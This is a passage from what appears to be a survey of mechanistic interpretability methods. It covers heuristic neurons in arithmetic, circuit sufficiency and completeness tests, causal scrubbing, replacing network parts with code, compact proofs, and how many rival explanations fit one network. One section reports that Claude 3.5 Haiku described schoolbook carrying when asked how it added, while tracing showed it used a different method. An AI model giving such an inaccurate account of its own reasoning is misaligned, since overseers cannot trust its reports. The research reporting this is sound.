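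Two kinds of ablation experiment tested this. In the first, removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that heuristic covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The second started from a single prompt. Removing neurons from the heuristics that should apply to that prompt impaired performance far more than removing the same number from heuristics that shouldn't.

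A shortage of applicable heuristics does not seem to explain the model's errors. In a sample of 50 prompts it answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, more heuristic neurons applied to the ones it got wrong, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. Nikankin and colleagues also followed another model, Pythia 6.9B, through training and found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

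These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter on the inputs their labels describe. They are weaker evidence against a single procedure, because an activation pattern doesn't show how the network produced it. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs some estimate of the difference between the two numbers, and hundreds of neurons could use the same estimate. In McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, each neuron responds to a certain set of answers, so the same classification would probably label those neurons as heuristics, even though a short formula describes all of them. A researcher could look for a shared estimate in Llama 3 and replace it with a different one, which should shift the activations of all the neurons for result ranges together.

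Nikankin and colleagues mention two further limits. Their categories are easy for people to recognise, and models that read one digit at a time might work differently because the schoolbook method needs separate digits.

### Later work on addition

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They described its activations in terms of features, simpler parts that a separately trained model picks out and that often have a recognisable meaning. The features formed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and 95 is the only number that fits both results.

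When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The tracing showed that it had used the two routes instead. A model learns to explain addition from the explanations in its training text, and these may not describe the method it learned for adding, so its explanation is not evidence of how it adds.

The two methods should also produce different errors. If the estimate is off by more than 5, combining it with the correct last digit makes the answer 10 too high or 10 too low. A forgotten carry only makes the answer too low, and only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Sorting a model's errors this way would be an easy test to run on many inputs.

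The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the right year was 1959+36=1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, matching the last digit of 9+9=18. The same lookup therefore covers different kinds of input, but the researchers did not work out how the model recognises that each one requires addition.

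Carries are harder to explain. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in language models. The experimenters changed the units circuit so that the new sum needed a carry, then checked whether the tens digit also rose, giving 582 instead of 572, for example. They concluded that the digit circuits work mostly independently and that other mechanisms probably handle carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that activations group by output digit, and within each group by the carry coming in from the right. The two findings are compatible because a separate component could compute the carry and add it to the same vector.

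Tests on unusual inputs have provided evidence against a general procedure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers for A+B and B+A. The failures with symbols could come from how the models represent the symbols rather than from the procedure they use, as could failures on numbers outside the trained range. The different answers for A+B and B+A are harder to explain that way, because both sums contain the same numbers.

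*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research that provides evidence of a more general mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Nikankin and colleagues' main model. The model reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, so it would work out five months after October the same way it computes 10+5. The mechanism places numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

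This may partly be the bag of heuristics described at another level. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 would respond to answers with a particular last digit, so it would look like a heuristic if studied alone. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that such circular features are only part of what the model uses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or rely on heuristics, and describes a mix as likely. It also raises the question of whether the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful to what the models do, since carries are essential to addition and remain difficult even for the most advanced models.

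### Different procedures for different inputs

An explanation can include different procedures for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a way to build such explanations in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, until it solved all 1,000 cases. They then used distributed alignment search to test seven hypotheses about what each layer held: one of the numbers by itself, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

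The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only their total remained by layer 11. Between those layers, every hypothesis except the total was only partly accurate. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but this "trivial model" is only the claim that the output depends on the inputs, so it has no intermediate steps that could be wrong.

A partial score is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the hypothesis might be right for most inputs or misleading for all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into groups and assign each group its own procedure. In their example, the network adds x and y first when x is at most 3, adds y and z first when x is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when x is larger. The intermediate value is therefore 2 + 5 = 7 for (2, 5, 4) and 5 + 4 = 9 for (5, 5, 4).

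To find the groups, the method treats each input as a point and links every pair of points. Each link has a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether swaps between the two inputs succeed in neither direction, one direction or both. For each procedure, an algorithm collects as many inputs as it can while keeping the average link weight above a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group, removes those inputs and repeats this with the rest. It assigns any inputs that no procedure can explain to the trivial model.

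An explanation then has two scores. Its faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy on the inputs it claims to explain. Its strength is the share of inputs it covers:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

Pîslar and colleagues also applied the method to a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate the inner part first, or convert the expression to "X or not Y" and evaluate that. For one pair of hypotheses about layer 10, the results were:

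| Accuracy required | Inputs covered by one hypothesis | Inputs covered by both together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% at most | 75% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

The two hypotheses together predict every swap within 48 of the 64 inputs, but there is no equally reliable account of the other 16. Reporting only the bottom row would suggest that either hypothesis explains the whole task, so reports of such results should give the coverage at several levels of accuracy.

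The groups need a further check because the algorithm selects inputs using the same swaps that determine the score, so it would find some well-connected groups even if swaps failed at random. One control would be to shuffle the link weights and see how large a group the algorithm still finds. Another useful check would be to describe each group by a rule, such as "x is at most 3", and test the rule on swaps that weren't used in the search.

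A network may use the same algorithm on inputs that fall into different groups at one layer. GPT-2 small might add x and y first on every input but finish sooner on some, so that layer 7 holds the sum for one input but x and y separately for another. Comparing the same inputs at neighbouring layers would help distinguish a difference in timing from a difference in algorithm.

### When the steps stop appearing

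Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, varied the number of steps while keeping the operation the same. They trained small versions of CODI, the method that compresses written reasoning into latent thoughts, on a chain of multiplications. The model receives x₁, x₂ and so on, and has to compute

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate state s₂ is 6×9+1=55, which reduces to 5 modulo 50. The answer s₃ is 5×4+1=21. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop task.

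On two-hop tasks, s₂ was readable throughout the six latent thoughts, while the last input went directly to the answer position. Swapping activations between prompts with the same last input but different values of s₂ made the model switch to the donor prompt's answer 80% of the time at the first latent thought, but only 0.5% of the time by the fifth. The model therefore uses s₂ only from the early thoughts, although s₂ remains readable in the later ones. The swaps are stronger evidence than readable intermediate results alone, because Aswal and colleagues also found readable intermediate results in a control model that feeds no thoughts back.

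On three-hop tasks, both intermediate states appeared in most of the trained models. With four or more hops, usually only the last intermediate state was readable, and sometimes the last two were. This was still true at 31 hops, and giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts made little difference.

#### Why the modulus matters

Changing the modulus had a larger effect. With a prime modulus, accuracy was low and even the last intermediate state disappeared from the latent thoughts. Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each step loses. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30. It reduces the 50 possible states to 5, and no later step can separate states that have merged. In general, multiplying by x merges states in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus.

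A prime modulus shares no factor greater than 1 with any smaller positive number, so no step merges different states into one, and the answer can depend on every input so far. Modulo 50, only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers keep all states distinct, so the last merging step is usually very recent. A model can then do fairly well with the last few steps and a rough summary of the earlier inputs.

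Their formula for d also gives the average loss per step if every state and every multiplier is equally likely. Losing one bit means halving the number of states one can tell apart. The last column shows the accuracy that Liang and Pan measured for CODI on sequences of up to 32 inputs:

| Modulus | Multipliers that merge states | Average loss per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 43, 47 (prime) | 0% | 0 bits | 8–9% |
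| 49 | 13% | 0.35 bits | 20% |
| 46 | 51% | 0.59 bits | 17% |
| 44 | 53% | 0.96 bits | 34% |
| 50 | 59% | 0.96 bits | 44% |
| 45 | 45% | 1.07 bits | 67% |
| 42 | 71% | 1.33 bits | 66% |
| 48 | 66% | 1.38 bits | 91% |

Accuracy broadly rises with the amount forgotten, which fits the explanation better than a simple split between prime and composite moduli. About half the multipliers modulo 46, for instance, merge states, but nearly all of those merge them only in pairs. The individual figures may be noisy, since a comparison model that wrote out its steps scored 100% modulo 41 but only 29% modulo 43.

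Liang and Pan found the same pattern without modular arithmetic, in a task that applies a series of fixed functions to 50 states. When none of the functions merged states, the late intermediate states were no longer readable on long sequences. When some functions merged states, every state in the series was readable for up to four steps. The procedure therefore does not change at a fixed number of steps.

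Liang and Pan trained a separate model for each maximum length, so their experiments don show one network switching procedures. The training for longer tasks included shorter sequences, so one could check whether the 31-hop model still works step by step on two-hop problems. The model may also keep the early states in a coarser form. If the next multiplier is 10, the model needs only the remainder of the current state modulo 5, and a method that looks for the exact state could miss that remainder. Probing for such remainders would show whether the model skips the early steps or carries them out with less information.

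### Does steering show that an operation happened?

A network could also cover many inputs by reusing a few operations in different combinations. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for such operations, which they call algorithmic primitives, in the language model Phi-4. One task was the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

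They recorded the activations at one layer while the model wrote out its reasoning, sorted them into 50 clusters, and labelled each cluster from the surrounding text. For a given cluster, they averaged the outputs of selected attention heads to obtain a vector v. They then added it to the residual stream h while the model worked on a problem:

h_new = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. The effects on the text that the model wrote included:

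| Vector | Intended effect | Effect on words about verification |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour routes up 56% | Up 104% |
| Generate a path | Number of different valid routes up 144% | Up 25% |
| Compute a distance | First distance calculation 87% earlier | Up 199% |
| Compare and verify | Words about comparison up 1,104% | Up 655% |

Each figure is the largest effect across several layers and strengths, so the typical effect is smaller. The vectors were also not very specific. Three of the four at least doubled the number of words about verification, although only one of them was for verifying.

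An increase in such words doesn't show that the model verified anything, because it could write "let me check this" more often without comparing any numbers. The nearest-neighbour result is better evidence, since it is difficult to choose the closest unvisited city each time without using the distances. Even then, the vector may only make the model more likely to start an operation that other components carry out. A successful injection also doesn't show that the model uses the same vector when nobody adds it. Subtracting the distance vector made distance calculations less likely, which is some evidence that the model does use it.

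To test whether the model carries out the operation, a researcher could add the nearest-neighbour vector and change one distance in the problem so that a different city becomes the closest. If the model does carry it out, its route should change to match. To test verification, the researcher could insert a wrong total and see whether the steered model corrects it more often.

Lippl and colleagues also tested whether the operations transfer between tasks. They took two vectors from a simple task, one for naming the first point of a path and one for naming the last, and added each while Phi-4 worked on the salesperson problem. Each vector made the model mention the matching city significantly more often, without significantly changing how often it mentioned the other city. This suggests that the model reuses an operation, or at least a signal that directs it to one end of a path. Adding two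 vectors produced a combined operation in some models but not in others.

The clusters can also be used to compare individual responses. Phi-4's answers to the traveling salesperson problem fell into two groups. In one, it searched through the possible routes, and in the other, it guessed a route and stopped. A single description of how Phi-4 solves the problem would be wrong for one of the groups.

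### Is a collection of rules an algorithm?

A collection of rules is itself an algorithm, in the sense that a short program could check which heuristics apply to "226 − 68", add up the scores they give to each number and output the number with the highest total. Pîslar and colleagues' combined procedures are likewise ordinary causal models, with variables and mechanisms that a researcher can test. In this sense, the title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is too strong.

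A table that lists the answer to every sum of two whole numbers below 1,000 is an algorithm with a million entries. If such a table counts as an explanation, then recording any network's outputs is enough to explain it, and saying that a network follows an algorithm no longer rules anything out.

We also learn less from a list of rules about untested inputs. If a network adds first on every input, swaps on a few hundred pairs are evidence about the rest, because the same step handles them all. Hundreds of separate rules would each need their own evidence, and a new input may fall under none of them. The list also doesn't explain why the answers are right. Carrying gives the right answer for numbers of any length because of how decimal notation works, whereas a set of heuristics is right only where their combined scores happen to favour the correct number.

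The difference between a compact algorithm and a table is a matter of degree. The method traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate with a table of last digits. It would be a compact algorithm if it held for all two-digit sums, even though it isn't the method taught in school. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified for each operation are closer to a table, unless a few shared quantities turn out to determine what they do. Anyone who offers a set of rules as an algorithmic explanation should therefore state how many rules it has, which inputs each one covers and how the network combines them when several apply.

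## Testing the whole explanation

An explanation can pass a test at every step and still fail as a whole. If each of four steps matches the network on 95% of inputs and the errors are independent, all four match on only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of inputs. With twenty such steps, the explanation could be wrong somewhere on every input, if no two steps fail on the same input.

Step-by-step tests can miss this because they can take a step's input from the network instead of from the explanation's previous step. To test the multiplication in sum-first, a researcher might read the network's own sum, multiply it by c, and compare the result with the network's answer. This test can't reveal an error in how the explanation describes the addition, because it starts from the sum the network computed. A test of the whole explanation runs the steps together, using each step's output as the next step's input.

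### Running only the circuit

The simplest test is to ablate everything outside the claimed circuit. If the circuit reproduces the behaviour alone, researchers call it sufficient. When Wang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small, they kept 26 attention heads and retained 87% of the logit difference.

The test runs the circuit with the network's own weights, so it can't detect a mistake about what the parts do. Someone who wrongly thought the S-Inhibition Heads copy names would have measured the same 87%. The score also means little without the circuit's size, since the whole network always scores 100%.

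A sufficient circuit can also leave out components that matter, so Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, K any set of components in the circuit, and F the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if, for every choice of K,

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that includes the three Name Movers but not the backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are missing. The circuit works well alone. But if the researcher removes the Name Movers from both the full model and the circuit, the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference, while the circuit has nothing left that copies the name. Wang and colleagues' final circuit includes the backup heads.

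A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tested whole classes of heads and random sets, and also searched for the worst sets. The search found some for which the circuit and the model differed greatly, so even this well-studied circuit is incomplete.

### When other components compensate

Backup heads also undermine necessity tests, in which a researcher removes a component and checks whether the behaviour weakens. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference of 3. When the researcher removes it, a later head that normally contributes nothing adds 1.8. The difference falls only to 2.8, so the first head looks almost irrelevant, although it normally supplies two-thirds of the total.

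The researcher can expose the compensation by freezing later components at their normal values. The difference then falls to 1, so the head's direct effect is 2. Its total effect is 0.2 because compensation offsets 90% of the direct effect.

Part of the compensation in GPT-2 small comes from heads that normally counteract the Name Movers. Head 10.7 lowers the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted, so it lowers the score less when those heads are missing. McDougall and colleagues described this mechanism in 2023 and estimated that it explained 39% of the compensation in a narrow task.

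In 2024, Rushing and Nanda measured compensation on ordinary text by removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. Every model compensated, but the compensation was generally incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. The final layer normalisation alone could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one contribution makes the others larger.

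Components can also be redundant without responding to one another. *Failure by Interference* examined how language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters handle balanced parentheses, and found many heads and neurons that make predictions independently. Some reliably promote the right token, while others often promote wrong ones, and the models make mistakes when the unreliable ones dominate. Removing one reliable component might change little, and removing an unreliable one might even improve the model.

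Researchers should therefore report the direct effect alongside the total effect, and also remove the component together with its suspected backups.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test of claims about what each part of a network depends on. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph of variables and specifies which part of the network holds each one. For every base input, the procedure is then:

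1. Replace everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs.
2. Replace each part that supposedly holds a variable with its activations from another input on which that variable has the same value.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, choosing new inputs each time.
4. Make all these replacements in a single run, and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

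For example, the base (2+3)×4 has the sum 5. To test whether certain activations hold the sum, a researcher can replace them with those from a donor, (1+4)×9, which has the same sum. If they do hold it, the output should stay at 20. If they actually hold a×c, the donor's 1×9=9 replaces the base's 2×4=8, and the output becomes 9+12=21. Researchers expect the answer to stay the same in causal scrubbing, whereas they usually expect a new answer in an interchange intervention.

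#### A network that checks parentheses

The researchers tried this on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and, read from the right, never has more opening than closing ones. They scored each hypothesis from 0%, for a loss as high as with randomly shuffled labels, to 100%, for the loss of the unaltered network:

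| Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third checks the other condition | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| A more detailed version, including how the network represents these results | 72% |

The scores look better than they are. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the 1.22 loss of the most detailed hypothesis. On the same scale, this constant guess would score 87%, almost as high as the first hypothesis.

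The scale produces high scores because the network is so confident that shuffling the labels raises its loss to 4.30. The hypotheses look better when judged by accuracy than by loss. One intermediate version had a loss of 0.56, about the same as the constant guess, but still classified 87% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

One of the method's developers later admitted to having been wrong about knowing how to interpret such scores.

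#### Other weaknesses

A hypothesis can also score high when it is only nearly correct. The 88% score did not show that the two heads were checking the first parenthesis too, because most strings that pass one test also pass the other. Opposite errors on different inputs can also cancel in the average loss.

Some hypotheses are impossible to test this way. If a part supposedly depends on a property that no other input in the dataset shares, there is nothing to swap in. The amount of computation can also grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, because the procedure visits a component once for every path from it to the output.

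The developer who questioned the scores suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviours of language models and measured how each one changed when they edited the prompt. AI agents then had to predict these changes. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

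This is some evidence against using those tools for that purpose, but it doesn't test any particular procedure. Someone with an algorithmic explanation could use the same design by running the procedure on the edited prompt. The comparison with people or agents who have only the transcript matters because they may be able to guess many outcomes without any explanation.

### Replacing components with code

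Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis to decide which swaps to make, but never runs the claimed operations. A stronger test is to write those operations as a program and run it in place of part of the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) formulates four conditions for this, which it calls axioms.

Researchers divide the network into parts and the program into the same number of steps. They also need a function α that turns activations into values of the program's variables, as a probe does, and a function γ that turns those values back into activations.

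For a given input, let Tᵢ be the network's activations after part i, and Hᵢ the program's result when it has run from the input through step i. Let hᵢ be step i alone, and let restᵢ stand for running the remaining parts of the network. The axioms are:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ) = Hᵢ |
| Component replaceability | restᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁)))) = the network's output |
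| Prefix replaceability | restᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ)) = the network's output |

Each condition has to hold on at least a share 1−ε of inputs, so ε is the error rate that the researcher accepts.

In sum-first, prefix equivalence requires the program's 5 to match the sum read from the network. Prefix replaceability requires the network to answer 20 when we replace its own sum with the program's 5, translated into activations. The component versions test one step at a time, taking that step's input from the network.

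#### A network that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and up to five variables that can be true or false. The network predicts whether any assignment of true and false makes all the clauses true. Its predictions were correct for 99.76% of test formulas.

With five variables there are only 32 possible assignments, and the proposed procedure tries them:

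1. Parse the text into ten clauses.
2. For each of 34 neurons, check whether the formula is true under the assignments to which that neuron responds.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if any of the neurons is active.

They learned a short decision tree for each neuron, which could include conditions such as "true under this assignment but not under that one". The table gives upper limits on the error rates, at 95% confidence:

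| Axiom | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The program predicts the final answer much better than it predicts the neurons. This is partly because a single wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure at step 2, while the answer is often the same whichever neuron is active.

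Checking only the output would have favoured a worse account of the neurons. In a simpler version of step 2, each neuron responds when the formula is true under any assignment on its list. This version's final answer differed from the network's at most 0.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. But its predictions of the neurons failed on 30.9% of inputs, compared with 18.2% for the trees.

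#### What component and prefix checks each catch

To show how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the first step of their own program so that it replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Each formula has ten clauses, so this affects nearly 10% of formulas. The results of the component checks on steps 2 and 3 did not change, because those checks take their inputs from the network. The error rate for prefix equivalence, however, rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at step 2 and from 1.3% to 3.2% at step 3.

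Component checks are better than prefix checks at locating a mistake. Suppose a program for (a+b)×c has a faulty adding step that never returns more than 9. When the true sum is 12, the prefix checks fail, but they don't show whether the multiplying step is right, because that step never receives a 12. A component check gives the multiplying step the 12 from the network, so it can show whether the multiplication is right.

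If every component has an error rate of at most ε, prefix equivalence after i steps fails on at most a fraction iε of inputs. With ε at 5%, this worst-case bound reaches 100% at 20 steps and is no longer informative. It can also be far too pessimistic, since the 18.2% error at step 2 of the 2-SAT program falls to 1.3% by the end.

#### How much the translations matter

The 2-SAT result depends on γ assigning a high activation to each neuron that the program predicts is active. It set these neurons to 2, although any value above 0.5 counted as active. When γ used 0.5 instead, replacing the first two steps changed the network's answer on about 25% of inputs. In the real network, several moderately active neurons may have to add up before the answer becomes "satisfiable", so "any neuron is active" is a simplification of step 3.

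The result also depends on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues tested the Clock explanation of a network that adds modulo 113. They counted two values as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the network and the rest of the program, and found no mismatches at the step that computes cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b). When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the program's values failed to match on essentially every input. The more lenient first rule ignores differences that don't affect the answer, which may include differences between rival procedures.

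Redundancy remains a problem too. If two parts of a network hold the same information and the program is wrong about both, replacing them one at a time may not reveal the errors, because the part left in place still supplies the right value. Palumbo and colleagues propose testing every combination of replacements, but acknowledge this isn't practical in its current form.

Palumbo and colleagues also sketched how to apply their axioms to the Mary-and-John circuit. They didn't complete the test, because the published explanation didn't specify how the model combines the outputs of heads with the same function, or exactly what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on.

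### Proving a minimum accuracy

All these tests use a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover every input in a stated range. An explanation can make the proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller. The networks' average accuracy is 99.92%.

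One can prove this figure by running a network on all 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, inputs, but that requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use the explanation to different degrees. Three of them give an idea of the trade-off:

| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's inside | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
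| Cubic | The separate routes through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because the head takes a weighted average, success on the relevant simple sequences guarantees success on the more varied ones. The sub-cubic proof goes further by grouping all numbers small enough to receive little attention.

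A proof has to use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5, and each unexplained part could reduce that lead by up to 2. With two unexplained parts, the right answer still wins by at least 1, but with three the worst-case reduction is 6, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer even if their effects always cancel in practice.

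Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of errors a key obstacle. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up.

The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some proofs treated the attention scores as varying only with a number's size. Their guarantees tended to be higher for networks where this was more accurate. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, though, the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

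*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing mechanistic explanations found by any method. A high guarantee reflects accuracy, and a short proof reflects simplicity. Wu and colleagues, for example, proved such guarantees for networks that multiply group elements. But a low guarantee can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof's bound is too loose.

#### The MLP as numerical integration

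The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLPs, which are harder to simplify because they are non-linear. In the Pizza account of modular addition, the MLP has to double an angle. Earlier work confirmed this by running every input, which treats the MLP as a table with 59×59=3,481 entries.

Yip and colleagues replaced the table with the area under a curve, which the neurons together approximate. If φ is a neuron's angle, the area is

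∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w(a+b−c)

taken over a full circle of angles. Each neuron acts like a rectangle under the curve. Its weights determine the width, and the value of the function at its angle determines the height.

This makes it possible to prove a limit on the error without running the network on any inputs. The curve that remains after separating out the linear half of the ReLU has a slope of at most 2 everywhere, so the height within a rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle. Adding up these errors, plus a small correction for output angles that aren't exactly 2φ, gives a limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

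For the four frequencies in the main network, the guaranteed limits on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, far above the actual errors of 3% to 5%. The limits are loose because the proof can't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. They still rule out an error as large as the integral, but they don't guarantee any particular accuracy for the whole network.

The formula fit some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. Those 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies. For that 82%, the median guaranteed limit on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a simple limit that doesn't use the integral.

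### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can check their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* describes a compiler that builds such networks by turning a program directly into weights. A method that fails to recover the program's variables and connections from a compiled network is unlikely to be reliable on a network whose algorithm is unknown.

Success on a compiled network is weaker evidence. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and adds no backup heads or leftover computation. Trained networks mix variables and contain many small effects that nobody has explained, so a method could work on a compiled network and fail on a trained one.

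Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic with InterpBench, a collection of networks published in 2024. They trained ordinary transformers so that interchange interventions would match a chosen procedure and parts outside the intended circuit would not affect the output. The trained networks kept the intended circuits, including a version of the Mary-and-John circuit, but their weights were more realistic than those of compiled networks. The researchers used them to compare methods for finding circuits.

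These networks may still be too easy a test. Their training suppresses computation outside the circuit, which removes much of the redundancy and compensation that make ordinary networks hard to explain. It also rewards the same kind of match that interchange interventions measure, which could favour methods based on patching.

*An Algebra of Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Kang, 2026) develops a formal system for reasoning about transformers and uses it to prove that several transformers constructed by hand carry out their algorithms. One performs a form of induction, and another handles balanced brackets of a single type. Such networks are useful for checking other methods because their algorithms are known, but their designers never had to find an unknown algorithm in trained weights.

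When the right answer is known, we can also test a method on a deliberately wrong explanation. Palumbo and colleagues discuss an example in which a model computes 1/x at a point where, according to the explanation, the value is x. Causal scrubbing allows swaps only between inputs with the same x, which also have the same 1/x, so the output never changes and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score.

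Interchange intervention accuracy is perfect too, for a similar reason. The axioms can detect the mistake if the translations α and γ have to be linear, because no linear function turns 1/x into x for more than two values of x. If the translations can be any function, α can compute the reciprocal itself, and the wrong explanation passes again. Anyone who reports a replacement test should therefore state how complex the translations were allowed to be.

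## When several procedures fit the same evidence

Two incompatible explanations can both pass every test a researcher applies. In the dispute over group multiplication, it took a third paper to work out what each side had right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that the field needs shared ways of checking its claims.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. An explanation is identifiable in the same sense if it is the only one that meets the criteria.

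### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that meet the field's usual criteria in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

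They tested two procedures for XOR. One works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and requires both conditions. The other works out "only A" and "only B", and accepts either:

| A, B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

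These are real rivals. The "at least one, not both" procedure has the same intermediate values for 0, 1 and 1, 0, while the other procedure has different ones. Many explanations of this one network nevertheless met each criterion:

| Criterion | What met it |
|---|---|
| The circuit computes XOR perfectly when run alone | 85 circuits |
| Every neuron in a circuit can be read as a logical operation that matches its activations | 45,543 readings, or about 536 per circuit |
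| Interchange intervention accuracy is 100% | 159 ways of matching neurons to the two procedures, with at least one for each |

A circuit can have hundreds of readings because a neuron's activation usually has more than one natural cut-off. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, A and B, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "at least one" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and "both" if it is between 1 and 2. Swapping activations can rule out one of these readings. If the neuron only represents "at least one", replacing a 2 with a 1 should not change the network's output, so a change in output is evidence against that reading.

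Swaps do exclude many candidates. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 114,230 readings that matched the activations, but when they tested 56 logical formulas for XOR with swaps, only four passed. The raw counts also overstate the number of distinct algorithms. Of the four formulas that passed, one is "at least one, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two are a similar pair with a redundant check added. Still, the first network matched two different procedures perfectly.

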